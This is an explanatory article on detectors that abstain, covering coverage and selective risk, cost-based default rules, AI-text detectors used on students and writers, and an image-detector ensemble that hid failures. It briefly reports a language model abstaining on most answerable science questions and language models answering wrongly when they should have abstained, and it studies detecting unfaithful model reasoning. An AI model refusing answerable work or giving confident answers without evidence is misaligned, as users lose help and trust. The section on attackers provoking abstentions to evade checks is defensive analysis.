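# Abstaining detectors: what should happen when a detector declines to decide, and how to measure how often it does

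## What an abstaining detector is, and how abstention can flatter its accuracy

A detector reports whether an item has a given property, called the target. For example, it might report whether a language model wrote an essay, whether a file is malicious, or whether a mathematical statement contains a planted error. The simplest detectors have two outputs, positive and negative, which are called verdicts. An abstaining detector has a third output, an abstention, which gives no verdict.

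Abstention protects people from unfounded verdicts, since a detector that must always answer will sometimes answer without evidence. It also changes what an accuracy figure means, because evaluators often compute accuracy over only the items that the detector decided. A detector that abstains on the hard items can therefore have high accuracy while deciding few of the items.

For example, software from Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities use, estimates how much of a student's essay a language model wrote. Turnitin's *How to access the AI Writing Report* describes four indicators that a teacher may see. A blue indicator shows the percentage of text that is likely AI-generated. An asterisk replaces the number when the result is between 1% and 19%, where the company considers results less reliable and false positives more likely. A gray indicator with no percentage means that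 the software could not process the submission, and an error icon means that processing failed. The gray indicator can result from an unsupported file type or language, or from a text with fewer than 300 or more than 30,000 words, according to UW-Superior's guide *Canvas*.

In practice, a high percentage works as a positive, zero as a negative, and the other indicators as abstentions. The match is imperfect, because the percentage measures a share of text and the teacher can still see from the asterisk that the result was above zero. Turnitin's best-known accuracy claim fits this reading because it leaves out the range that the asterisk now hides. The company put its false-positive rate below 1% for documents with more than 20% AI writing, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023).

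### Why a detector abstains, and what happens next

The gray indicator and the asterisk have different causes. A failure abstention comes from a fault in the pipeline, such as an unreadable file or a timeout, and carries no information about the item's class. An uncertainty abstention comes from weak or conflicting evidence about the item. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for a system that combines several detectors of AI-generated images. The system's abstentions were all failure abstentions, caused by decoding errors, unsupported colour modes and hardware faults.

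A teacher can convert an unreadable file and submit it again, but conversion won't help when the detector abstains because an essay's style gives mixed evidence. A minimum length is one borderline case. It is formally a file requirement, but it probably exists because short texts give a detector little evidence.

*When "Benign" Is Unverified* (Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting malware in snapshots of computer memory, follows an earlier survey in separating two kinds of uncertainty, ambiguity and novelty. An item is ambiguous if it lies near the boundary between classes, and novel if it lies outside anything in the training data.

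A system needs a rule for what happens to an item when the detector abstains. A fail-open rule passes the item as if the detector had cleared it, a fail-closed rule blocks or flags it, and a referral rule sends it to a person or a second test.

The rule for handling abstentions can hide them from anyone who looks only at final outcomes. *Probabilistic Sensing, Deterministic Authority* (2026) replayed the same stored observations from AI models through decision systems with different rules. In one noisy setting, the system decided 100% of cases when it turned every "unknown" into a denial, but 60% when it escalated the unknowns instead. An auditor therefore has to count abstentions at the detector's output, before the rule is applied.

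### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of all items on which the detector gives a verdict. Selective risk is the error rate among the items it decided.

coverage = items decided / all items

selective risk = wrong verdicts / items decided

Suppose a detector receives 1,000 essays, gives a verdict on 700 and gets 35 of those wrong. Its coverage is 70% and its selective risk is 5%. The selective risk excludes the other 300 essays.

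The research literature writes the same quantities as expectations. In the notation of Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, a selective classifier is a pair (f, g). The function f assigns a class to item x, and g(x) equals 1 if the system releases that answer and 0 if it outputs "don't know". With y as the true class and ℓ as the loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

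coverage φ = E[g(x)]

selective risk R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ

On a test set, averages replace the expectations, and the formulas reduce to the two fractions above. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) call one minus coverage (1 − φ) the rejection rate.

Dividing by φ can make a detector's results look better than they are, most obviously when it rejects every input. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, point out that a classifier trivially achieves zero risk this way. Strictly, the formula then divides zero by zero. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, avoid this problem by setting accuracy to zero whenever coverage is zero.

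Real systems do reach this extreme. The full pipeline that Chudasama and colleagues tested sent 97.7% of its memory snapshots to an analyst and called none of them benign or malicious, so it had no error rate to report. With every uncertainty check switched off, it still sent 95.3% to an analyst.

### Matched pairs

Counting items one at a time has another weakness, unrelated to abstention. *DecisionPivot* (2026), a benchmark for models that make yes-or-no decisions, gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to two contrasting cases and gets half of them right without telling them apart.

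Matched pairs can reveal when abstention makes a detector look more accurate than it is. A matched pair is two items that differ only in whether they have the target property, such as a theorem and the same theorem with one inequality reversed, or a computer's memory before and after infection. A matched pair is decisive if the detector's outputs identify one member as the target, rightly or wrongly.

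decisive-pair coverage = decisive pairs / all pairs in the test set

decisive accuracy = decisive pairs with the right member picked / decisive pairs

The evaluator fixes the number of pairs in the test set before the run and keeps in the count any pair the detector fails to decide.

"Decisive-pair coverage" is not an established name, and papers may call the same quantity coverage, decisive coverage or joint coverage. These labels also change meaning from paper to paper, so two coverage figures may not be comparable. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) use "coverage" for the share of pairs whose members receive different verdicts. Chudasama and colleagues apply "decisive coverage" to single snapshots, and *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) applies it to language-model replies that take a side. Studies of human preference use "decisive" for comparisons that do not end in a tie, and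 *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) discards ties.

### Two detectors on 200 pairs

Suppose an evaluator runs two detectors on the same 200 matched pairs. Detector A decides 40 pairs and picks the correct member in 38 of those. Detector B decides 180 and picks the correct member in 153.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the test set | 200 | 200 |
| Decisive pairs | 40 | 180 |
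| Right member picked | 38 | 153 |
| Wrong member picked | 2 | 27 |
| Decisive-pair coverage | 20% | 90% |
| Decisive accuracy | 95% | 85% |
| Right picks as a share of all pairs | 19% | 76.5% |

B found the right member in 153 pairs, about four times as many as A's 38, but a brochure that printed only decisive accuracy would show A ahead by ten points.

That does not make B the better choice for every buyer. B picked the wrong member 27 times and A only twice, so A may be worth having where a wrong pick is ruinous and people can examine the 160 pairs it left undecided. The choice depends on how much harm errors and abstentions do. But the 95% does not show that A is better at telling the members apart, because the two accuracies describe different sets of pairs. Both figures are consistent with B having been right on all 40 pairs that A decided.

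Abstaining is meant to raise a detector's accuracy, so higher accuracy after abstention is not in itself suspicious. A detector that would be right on 85% of items if forced to answer could reach 100% accuracy at 85% coverage by abstaining on exactly its own mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot measure real systems against this ideal. But a detector that is worse at identifying its own mistakes can also raise its accuracy by answering less often. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (2026), a study of defibrillators that classify heart rhythms, accounts for this by comparing its own abstention method with four others at equal coverage, with each method abstaining on the same number of heart recordings.

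Cheng and colleagues report a result similar to detector A's. They trained Euston, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to judge whether mathematical statements are true, and tested it on 200 pairs of true and false statements. Euston gave the two statements different verdicts in 41% of the pairs, and 84.1% of those picks were right. That works out to 82 decided pairs and 69 right picks out of 200. Training did help, since the untrained base model decided 21% of pairs and was right on 40.5% of those. But Cheng and colleagues warn that the 84.1% is easy to over-claim, and it describes well under half of the test.

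The Euston results also show why coverage of single items cannot stand in for coverage of pairs. The model returned a readable verdict on 399 of the 400 statements, so an evaluator who counted only missing answers would have put coverage above 99%. Yet 118 pairs remained undecided. The published rates imply that the model labelled both members false on about 89 of those pairs, and the same tendency led it to reject 51.5% of the true statements.

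Abstentions also change the denominator in ordinary evaluations. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested automated judges that rate text against written criteria, and removed abstentions before computing accuracy. On one set of dialogues, accuracy was computed from 208 ratings for one judge, 202 for another, and 225 for the versions that could not abstain. The study reports these counts, and also that on one criterion, recovery from errors, the first judge abstained on 17 of 25 dialogues and was wrong on all 8 that it rated. If it had rated the other 17 equally badly, its overall accuracy would have been lower.

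### From Chow's reject option to selective classification

Engineers have studied abstention since the 1950s under the name "reject option". C. K. Chow analysed it in 1957 for machines that recognise printed characters, and returned to it in 1970. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) summarises his rule as abstaining whenever no class reaches a set probability given the evidence. Chow assumed that the designer fully knows the underlying probability distributions, which builders of detectors rarely do.

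In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener recast the problem for systems that learn from examples and named the exchange of coverage for accuracy the risk-coverage trade-off. They asked how much coverage a classifier can keep if it must never err. If the labels contain no noise and the classifier chooses among a finite number of candidate rules, the share of inputs it must reject shrinks towards zero as training examples accumulate. This does not hold in general. For linear classifiers, which separate classes with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, they constructed a distribution on which the classifier must reject every input to guarantee zero error.

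Geifman and El-Yaniv brought the approach to deep neural networks in 2017. On ImageNet, a large image-labelling benchmark, their method guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while answering on almost 60% of the test images. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's top five. In 2024, Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 competing methods on 44 datasets and found no clear winner.

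This tradition concerns abstentions caused by uncertainty. Chow's rule does not apply to a file that will not open, because the system never obtains a probability to compare with the threshold. *Cherry-pick Override* similarly objects that a single reject option merges different reasons for withholding an answer. Contradictory evidence and insufficient evidence, for example, are different problems, though either can leave a detector without a verdict.

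### Forced verdicts and free abstentions

Builders and evaluators can make the mistake of forcing a verdict where the evidence supports none, or the opposite mistake of treating every abstention as harmless.

Most automated fact-checking systems cannot reliably predict when a claim has too little evidence, so they force a verdict, even though two of the field's standard datasets include a label for such claims, according to *MiniVer-V* (2026). *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which large language models, given insufficient context, tended to answer wrongly instead of abstaining. It also cites evidence that a model's stated confidence is an unreliable guide to when it should abstain.

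Under referral, each abstention also takes up an examiner's time, which is why Chudasama and colleagues write that "a system that defers often is expensive, not safe". A system may also abstain on cases that could be decided. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight language models on multiple-choice science questions, some with no valid option. ChatGPT Astra had the highest median accuracy and also the highest abstention rate, 68.6%. It abstained on 63% of the questions that did have a valid option.

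*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) treats tied scores as a form of abstention. It examines 3,662 pairs of responses that tied when a model scored each response separately, although the reference standard preferred one of the two. Comparing the two responses directly produced a pick for 97.9% of these pairs, with 78.5% accuracy, so much of the apparent indecision came from scoring them separately.

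*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that audit medical reasoning in patient records, measures two mistakes separately. Its over-commitment rate is the share of indeterminate cases that receive a definite verdict, and its over-abstention rate is the share of determinate cases that receive none. A system can score zero on over-abstention by always giving a definite verdict, or on over-commitment by never giving one.

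## Choosing what happens when the detector abstains

Every abstention leads to some action. A teacher who gets no verdict on an essay still has to mark it, and a mail server with an unscanned attachment either delivers it or holds it back. Leaving the item alone counts as an action too, because it has the same effect as a negative verdict. The builder therefore has to choose a default action, and should base it on who suffers from a false alarm, who suffers from a miss, and how badly.

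### Opposite safe defaults

Computer security has long handled this problem by refusing access. Massacci's *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* traces this approach to fail-safe defaults, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975. The principle holds that a system should deny access unless someone has granted it. They reasoned that a mistake in a system that grants permissions tends to lock somebody out, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a system that lists prohibitions tends to let somebody in, which can go unnoticed.

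*PolicyGuard* (2026) applies the principle to a detector that looks for confidential data in the prompts developers send to AI coding assistants. The detector blocks a prompt if its classifier takes longer than ten seconds, fails to connect, or returns an unreadable or unrecognised answer. The justification is that leaked data cannot be recalled, while a wrongly blocked prompt only inconveniences a developer.

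By similar reasoning, a detector that accuses people should follow the opposite rule and make no accusation when it abstains. A student who isn't accused is in the same position as before she submitted her essay. An accusation changes her position, so it needs evidence, just as access needs permission in Saltzer and Schroeder's scheme. Both systems withhold the step that needs justification, although refusing access is fail-closed and making no accusation is fail-open.

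But withholding a step is not always safe. Massacci argues that Saltzer and Schroeder tacitly assumed that a system's purpose is to provide information. If Alice asks for more files and the request fails, she still has the files she had before. A system that controls physical objects is different. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, an attack cut a heating system's internet connection, and the heaters kept rebooting to restore it until the heating shut down. Massacci also cites the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which, on his account, faulty sensors gave the software wrong readings and it blocked the pilots' attempts to override it. He notes that a US government catalogue of security measures tells organisations to choose between failing open and failing closed, without explaining how to choose.

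A fail-closed rule also has to act before the action it is meant to block. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which concerns controls on AI agents, distinguishes denying an action before it runs from denying it afterwards, which only withholds the result. Only denial beforehand can prevent an irreversible operation. For example, a scanner that reads an email after the server has sent it cannot usefully fail closed, because it can no longer stop the email.

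### Deriving the rule from costs

The choice can be made exact by putting a cost on each outcome. Suppose that, given everything the detector has observed, an item has the target property with probability p. A miss costs m, a false alarm costs f, and a referral costs r. Correct verdicts cost nothing, and for now the referral always finds the right answer. The expected costs of the three possible actions are:

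clear the item: p × m

flag the item: (1 − p) × f

refer the item: r

Referring is cheaper than clearing when r is less than p × m, which means p is above r/m. It is cheaper than flagging when r is less than (1 − p) × f, which means p is below 1 − r/f. The detector should therefore refer the item when

r/m < p < 1 − r/f

and should clear it below this band and flag it above. The band exists only if its lower end is below its upper end, which rearranges to

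r < mf / (m + f)

The right-hand side is the expected loss from a verdict in the worst case, p = f/(m + f), where clearing and flagging are equally bad. If a referral has a higher expected loss than this, a verdict is always better.

Suppose a wrongful accusation has a loss of 20, a missed case a loss of 5 and a referral a loss of 1. The limit on r is then 100/25, or 4, so referral is worth having. The band runs from 1/5 to 1 − 1/20, or from 0.20 to 0.95, and includes an essay with a 90% chance of being machine-written. The expected loss is 4.5 for clearing that essay, 2 for flagging it and 1 for referring it. The detector should therefore refer the essay, or flag it if referral isn't available.

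If the two error costs are swapped, so that a miss costs 20 and a false alarm 5, the band runs from 0.05 to 0.80. The detector now needs very strong evidence to clear an item and can flag one on weaker evidence. This is closer to *PolicyGuard*'s situation.

When both errors cost 1, the band runs from r to 1 − r, which is Chow's rule for two classes. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this rule does not require the exact value of p. If a rejection costs 0.2, a system that knows p is above 0.8 can give a positive verdict without knowing whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. For builders who lack the probabilities Chow assumed, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that searches directly for the two thresholds with the lowest total cost.

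The calculation changes if nobody follows up. Under fail-open, an abstention then has the same expected loss as clearing, p × m. Under fail-closed, it has the same expected loss as flagging, (1 − p) × f. Fail-open has the lower expected loss whenever p is below f/(m + f), which is 0.80 with the values of m and f given above for accusations.

The three costs usually fall on different people. A false accusation hurts the student, a miss hurts the students who did their own work, and a referral takes the teacher's time. A school that counts only its own costs will set f too low and r too high, and both errors narrow the band in which someone looks at the essay before the student is accused.

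### What each default does to 1,000 items

Suppose a detector receives 1,000 items, of which 100 are targets. It flags 45 targets and 5 other items, clears 5 targets and 695 others, and abstains on 50 targets and 200 others. Its coverage is 75% and its selective risk is 10 errors in 750, or 1.3%. Recall, the share of targets that a system catches, depends heavily on what happens to the 250 items on which the detector abstains.

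| | Decided items only | Fail-open | Fail-closed | Referral to a perfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets caught | 45 of 50 | 45 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Recall | 90% | 45% | 95% | 95% |
| Other items flagged | 5 of 700 | 5 of 900 | 205 of 900 | 5 of 900 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.7% | 0.6% | 22.8% | 0.6% |
| Items to review | none | none | none | 250 |

Under a fail-open rule without follow-up, every abstention on a target is a miss. The system misses 55 targets, 50 through abstentions and only 5 through wrong verdicts. A buyer who read "90% recall" and installed the detector with this rule would catch half as many targets as they expected. A fail-closed rule raises recall but flags 300 items, fewer than a third of which are targets.

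With the accusation costs from before (20 for a false accusation, 5 for a miss and 1 for a referral), the costs of the 250 abstentions total 250 under fail-open, 4,000 under fail-closed and 250 under referral. Fail-open and referral are equal because 20% of the abstained items are targets, which is the lower end of the referral band. If the two error costs are swapped, the total is 1,000 under either fail-open or fail-closed and still 250 under referral.

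Real reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewer recognised only 80% of the referred targets, the system's recall would be 85%, and any innocent items the reviewer flagged would add to the false alarms. A referral rule therefore needs its own error rates, measured on the kinds of items that are difficult for the detector.

*SIFT* (2026) uses a similar cost calculation to choose how often a detector should abstain. The detector looks for unfaithful reasoning, which is written reasoning that does not reflect how a language model reached its answer. The calculation adds the expected cost of misses and false alarms on the items the detector decides to a fixed cost of human review for the rest. Assuming that 40% of the reasoning is unfaithful, *SIFT* finds that abstaining on 40–50% of items is best when misses are expensive. It offers this as a guide to choosing an operating point and does not claim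 that one rate suits everyone.

That formula uses the same share of targets at every level of coverage. This simplification matters for other detectors because it is right only if they abstain on targets and other items at the same rate. The detector in the example abstains on half of the targets but only 22% of the other items. Its recall is 90% among the items it decides, so the formula would predict 7.5 misses among them, when there are 5. A builder with labelled test data can avoid this error by counting the targets among the abstentions.

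The log should record each abstention separately from the action that followed it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* calls for an "unevaluated" state for cases that never received a verdict, because counting them as compliant inflates reliability estimates and counting them as violations deflates them. Whether a published score should count abstentions as errors is a separate decision.

### When waiting brings more evidence

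A detector can refer a case to a person only if someone is free to review it. A car approaching a reported accident has nobody to ask, but it may receive more reports as it drives. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) tested whether the car should wait for those reports before deciding, using a simulated network in which vehicles warn each other by radio about hazards ahead and some send false reports.

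The study's system, CREST, gives each report a weight between 0 and 1, which is the product of the sender's trust score, the sender's closeness to the hazard, and the freshness of the report. CREST then combines the reports into a degree of support for "hazard" and another for "no hazard". Reports that contradict each other increase a third quantity, which represents ignorance. If the two degrees of support differ by at least 0.10, the vehicle decides. Otherwise it waits and recalculates every second, using the reports it has by then.

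The study's main comparison tested CREST against two complete published systems, which also compute trust differently. To isolate the effect of waiting, a second comparison tested CREST against a forced binary rule, which weighs and combines reports as CREST does but has a threshold of zero, so it decides as soon as it has a report. CREST and the forced rule ran on a simulated street grid with 150 vehicles. In fourteen kinds of attack, dishonest vehicles hid real hazards, invented false ones or lied about their position. Each attack ran with about 10%, 25% and 40% of vehicles dishonest. With an attack-free control, this made 43 conditions, each simulated 20 times.

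The study compared three policies for vehicles that were still undecided when they reached the reported hazard. The "no action" policy keeps the vehicle on its route. The "best guess" policy, which the study calls CREST+T, follows whichever side has more support, even if the difference is slight. The "cautious" policy, or CREST+I, sends the vehicle on a detour.

| Errors per 1,000 encounters | Missed hazards | Unnecessary detours |
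|---|---|---|
| Forced binary rule | 100.1 | 94.8 |
| CREST, no action | 136.9 | 65.9 |
| CREST, best guess (CREST+T) | 96.1 | 81.0 |
| CREST, cautious (CREST+I) | 84.5 | 123.2 |

Waiting and then guessing beat the forced rule on both kinds of error in all 43 conditions. Vehicles that waited had more reports when they decided, and on average they decided to detour only about one metre closer to the hazard. Waiting and then doing nothing missed 36.8 more hazards per 1,000 encounters than the forced rule. The three policies give the same decision whenever a vehicle had enough evidence, so all the differences between them come from the 5.4% of encounters in which the vehicle remained unsure.

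Abasıkeleş-Turgut leaves the choice of policy to the application, but the table shows how the policies trade misses against detours. Moving from "best guess" to "cautious" avoids 11.6 misses and adds 42.2 detours, so caution is worthwhile if a missed hazard is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a detour. Moving from "no action" to "best guess" avoids 40.8 misses and adds 15.1 detours, so "no action" is the better of these two only if a detour is at least 2.7 times as bad as a missed hazard. That is hard to imagine when the hazard is a crash or a flooded road.

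The results come from a simulation of one city grid with perfect radio reception, and the size of the effect depends on how much evidence is available. With 300 vehicles instead of 150, the detector remained unsure in only 1.8% of encounters, and the extra misses from taking no action fell from 36.8 to 6.0 per 1,000. The lesson also applies to fewer cases than the cost rule. A vehicle gains evidence by waiting, but waiting adds no evidence about an essay, so somebody has to look for more, for example by asking for drafts or talking to the student.

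### AI-text detectors in education and publishing

Detectors of machine-written text are the clearest case for fail-open. A false alarm harms one identifiable person, who then has to prove that she did not use a machine. In 2023, the education news site EdSurge reported on William Quarterman, a student at the University of California, Davis, whose professor accused him of using ChatGPT in a history exam, relying partly on the commercial detector GPTZero. Quarterman cleared himself with the log of changes to his Google Doc, which the detector had never seen. A student whose writing program kept no such log would have had a harder time.

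Turnitin moved towards abstention in two steps. In May 2023, after its software had processed 38.5 million submissions, the company added an asterisk to scores below 20%, THE Journal reported. It had found that false positives were more common in that range than it had believed, though according to EdSurge it gave no figure for the difference. At this stage the asterisk was only a warning that the score was less reliable, as an earlier Turnitin help page, *AI Writing Detection*, explains.

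Under the current rule, the asterisk replaces the score. According to Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report*, the software also highlights no text in this range, though reports generated before July 8, 2024 may still show a number. A teacher who sees the asterisk today has no percentage or highlighted sentences to cite, which makes an accusation harder to support. Turnitin also tells teachers not to use the detector as the sole basis for action against a student, so even a high score is supposed to lead to a human judgement.

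The 20% threshold refers to the share of the text that the software attributes to a machine. It is not a probability, so it cannot be used directly in the cost rule. A student who had a language model write 15% of an essay should get an asterisk even if the software is right about every sentence, and under fail-open that student goes unnoticed. Turnitin accepts such misses to reduce false accusations.

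The same two harms arise in publishing, where the stakes for the individual are higher. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, tested five detectors on ten of its own articles for *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026). All ten were from 2022 or earlier and therefore almost certainly written by people. Pangram scored every article at 0% AI, Originality.ai at most 1%, and Grammarly at most 9%. ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5.3% to 76.3%, including 66% for an obituary of Joan Didion, and Sidekicker.ai scored every article at 71% or higher. The Guild concluded that publishers should never cancel a contract or withdraw a book because of a detector's result alone.

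This test can show that a detector is dangerous to writers, but not that it works. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* notes that the good scores show few false alarms but are little evidence that the tools catch machine-written text. A program that printed "0%" for every input would have matched Pangram's perfect result, as would a detector that abstained on everything, if its abstentions counted as clearances.

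Epoch AI, a research institute, ran the missing half of the test on detector versions available in June 2026. It used 495 passages by 99 human authors, 297 passages that language models wrote from a short prompt, and 297 that the models wrote in imitation of a particular author. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, and all three detectors in the test caught nearly everything written from a short prompt. Pangram's clean result with the Guild was therefore not due to a general failure to flag text. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Originality.ai also flagged 16 of the 165 passages of human fiction, a weakness the Guild's test could not have revealed because it used only ten news articles.

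Epoch AI's results also depend on how an in-between answer is counted. Pangram and GPTZero can return "Mixed" when a text seems to be partly human and partly machine-written. Epoch AI counted this as a failure to detect, since none of its passages were mixed. Counting it as a detection would cut Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1%, so about 12 of its 30 misses were "Mixed" answers. Neither detector returned "Mixed" for any human passage, so on this sample, sending the "Mixed" texts to an editor would have recovered those misses without sending any human-written passages for review. Texts that a person drafted and a machine polished would probably be harder to sort.

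Before comparing detectors, a school or publisher could decide how much it will tolerate false accusations and missed AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025) offer a framework for choosing a detector by those tolerances in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They tested detectors on 1,992 passages in six everyday genres, including news, reviews and novels, and found that open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text, while Pangram's error rates were close to zero. With differences that large, the choice of detector can matter more than the choice of default for abstentions.

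The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the user does with the verdict. In October 2026, NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* quoted Neil Clarke, editor of the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which closed to submissions for a time in 2023 after their number doubled. He does not screen manuscripts with detectors, but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," he said. Magazines reject most of what they receive, so a wrongful rejection does less damage than a public charge of cheating. If the loss assigned to a false alarm falls from 20 to 2 and the other losses stay the same, the upper end of the referral band drops from 0.95 to 0.50, so an editor can act on much weaker evidence.

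Rejection still does harm, though. The same NPR report describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience. Several detectors flagged a sample she had written herself for a prospective client. The client said the decision was based on experience and fit, but McGraw believes she lost the job because of the detectors. She now avoids certain words and sometimes leaves out commas to seem more human. McGraw at least knew about the result and could respond to it. A writer who gets an ordinary rejection slip can't contest a detector that nobody mentioned, so quiet rejection makes each false alarm less harmful but harder to discover.

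### People who provoke abstentions

A weakness of fail-open is that an attacker can get a malicious file through by making the detector abstain, without needing a negative verdict.

An abstention can also be easier to cause than a wrong verdict. Abasıkeleş-Turgut proves this for CREST. Suppose a vehicle has correctly decided that a hazard is real, and the support for "hazard" exceeds the support for "no hazard" by 0.30. With the threshold at 0.10, dishonest reports need a combined weight above 0.20 to make the vehicle abstain, but at least 0.40 to reverse its decision. The proof covers CREST's way of combining reports, but the idea applies to any detector with a middle band, since an item has to cross that band to get from one verdict to the other.

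A fail-closed system is vulnerable to a different attacker, one who wants to stop other people's work. That attacker only has to make the detector fail, and the system then blocks everybody. If *PolicyGuard*'s classifier goes offline, no developer behind it can send a prompt. A builder who expects attacks therefore has to consider which outcome the attacker wants before deciding that blocking is safe.

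Referring abstentions to reviewers removes much of the reward for provoking an abstention, because the input then gets a closer look. This works only while reviewers can keep up. An attacker who can easily produce abstentions can fill the queue, and a tired reviewer may start to approve everything in it.

A second automatic test costs less than human review and can run on every abstention. It helps most when it uses different evidence from the first, such as the log of edits in Quarterman's case. If both detectors rely on style, the same essays are likely to be difficult for both, so the second may add little.

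Limits on repeated attempts matter because a small chance of getting past the detector grows quickly with each try. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65%. A system can cap the number of attempts, or send an item to a person after the second or third abstention.

Such limits should not punish people, because honest people cause abstentions too. Abasıkeleş-Turgut tried a version of CREST that lowered the trust score of any vehicle whose reported position looked implausible. This reduced decision errors when attackers lied about their position, but measurement noise made some honest reports look false, so the system excluded honest vehicles. The study kept a version that drops the suspicious report without changing the sender's score.

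## Making a broken detector abstain instead of guess

Many programs return a verdict when something goes wrong, so a rule for handling abstentions does not apply. Suppose a detector scores images from 0 to 1, where 1 means AI-generated. To keep one corrupt file from stopping a batch of thousands, its programmer adds an exception handler (code that runs when an operation fails) that returns 0.0. The batch finishes, but 0.0 is also the score for an image that is almost certainly real, so every later step treats the corrupt file as an image the detector confidently judged to be real.

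Singh and colleagues found this mistake in their own system. It runs three detectors of AI-generated images: Swin, Nonescape and AIDE. AIDE comes in three trained versions, so the system produces five scores. A fusion model combines them into one probability that the image is AI-generated. Originally, each detector returned 0.0 when it could not decode an image. The same code had produced the fusion model's training data, which therefore also contained false zeros.

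Other faults were harder to notice. On Apple computers, a bug made AIDE return NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation) for every image. The fusion model treats NaN as a missing score, so it used the other two scores but reported the result as the joint output of all five. The same document received a probability of 1.00 on one run and 0.02 on another. Swin also lists its two classes in the opposite order from the other detectors, so a program that read its output by position reversed every verdict. The team catalogued eleven such defects, and in nine of them the failure produced a normal-looking value.

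### A separate type for failure

Singh and colleagues responded with a contract that every detector has to follow:

1. A detector that fails returns `None`, which no program can mistake for a score. It never returns 0.0 to signal a failure.
2. NaN and infinite values count as failures. The system converts them to `None` and records which detector failed.
3. If every detector fails, the system raises an error and gives no probability.

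The second rule matters because the fusion model handles NaN and `None` the same way, so without the conversion nobody would learn that a score was missing. When only some detectors fail, the system still gives a probability, but marks it as "degraded" and lists the detectors that failed.

The team also added checks for the two faults described above. AIDE now processes a fixed dummy image when it loads and switches to the CPU if the result is not a finite number. The program looks up Swin's classes by name and abstains if the expected name is missing.

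### Where the contract broke

Singh and colleagues ran 2,080 ordinary test images, and no detector failed on any of them, so these images could not show whether the contract worked. They then constructed 14 inputs to provoke failures, including images in unusual colour formats, an animated GIF, a truncated file and a 6,000 by 6,000 pixel image. The detectors handled most of these normally. Three files were unreadable: an empty one, one with a corrupt checksum, and a text file with a .jpg extension. For these, all five scores were missing and the system raised an error, as the third rule requires.

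Two images caused only some of the detectors to fail, and here the system gave a confident answer that contradicted its remaining evidence.

| Image size in pixels | Missing scores | Remaining scores | Final probability of "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 4 of 5 | 0.019 | 0.9985 |
| 4096 × 3 | 3 of 5 | 0.2824 and 0.2245 | 0.9991 |

All the remaining scores pointed to "real". The system marked both results as degraded, but a program that read only the probability would have labelled both images AI-generated.

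The problem came from the fusion model, which consists of 100 small decision trees. At each branching point, a tree compares one score with a threshold and goes left or right. If the score is missing, the tree takes a default branch, which it should have learned from training examples with missing scores. This model's training data contained no such examples, so its default branches were meaningless. Singh and colleagues confirmed the problem by giving the model the same kind of substitute for all five scores.

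| Substitute for all five scores | Final probability of "AI" |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.0006 |
| The average value of each score | 0.5990 |
| Missing | 0.9995 |

Half of the images in the main test set were AI-generated, so a model with no evidence should return a score near 0.5. Zeros instead produced near-certainty that the image was real. The new contract replaced the zeros with missing values, which produced near-certainty that the image was AI-generated, although the system now reported that something was wrong.

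Training on data with missing scores helps somewhat. With half of the scores deleted at random, the accuracy of a fusion model trained on complete data fell from 98.1% to 73.3%. Models trained on data with the same gaps reached about 90%, with little difference between filling the gaps with zeros, filling them with averages and leaving them as missing values.

But real faults tend to occur together, so random deletion imitates them poorly. The three versions of AIDE share a preprocessing step that selects small patches of the image, which fails on images of extreme shape. If each version failed on 10% of images, all three would fail together on one image in 1,000 if the failures were independent, but on one in ten if they shared a cause. Training also covers only the kinds of failure that the model's builders have thought of. For this reason, Singh and colleagues withdrew their earlier advice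 to rely on training and now recommend handling faults with a fixed rule outside the model.

### The quorum rule

Under their quorum rule, the system abstains unless at least two distinct detector architectures return a score. Counting architectures is safer than counting scores. If Swin and Nonescape both failed, AIDE would still supply three scores, but all three would depend on the same preprocessing.

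On the 1 × 1 image, only Nonescape returned a score, so the quorum rule makes the system abstain. On the 4096 × 3 image, Nonescape and Swin both returned scores, which satisfies the quorum, so with that rule alone the system would still have returned the fusion model's 0.9991. A second rule fixes this by bypassing the fusion model whenever scores are missing and averaging the ones that remain. The average here is 0.2535, or "real". According to the paper's abstract, the quorum prevents both failures, but on its own it would prevent only the first.

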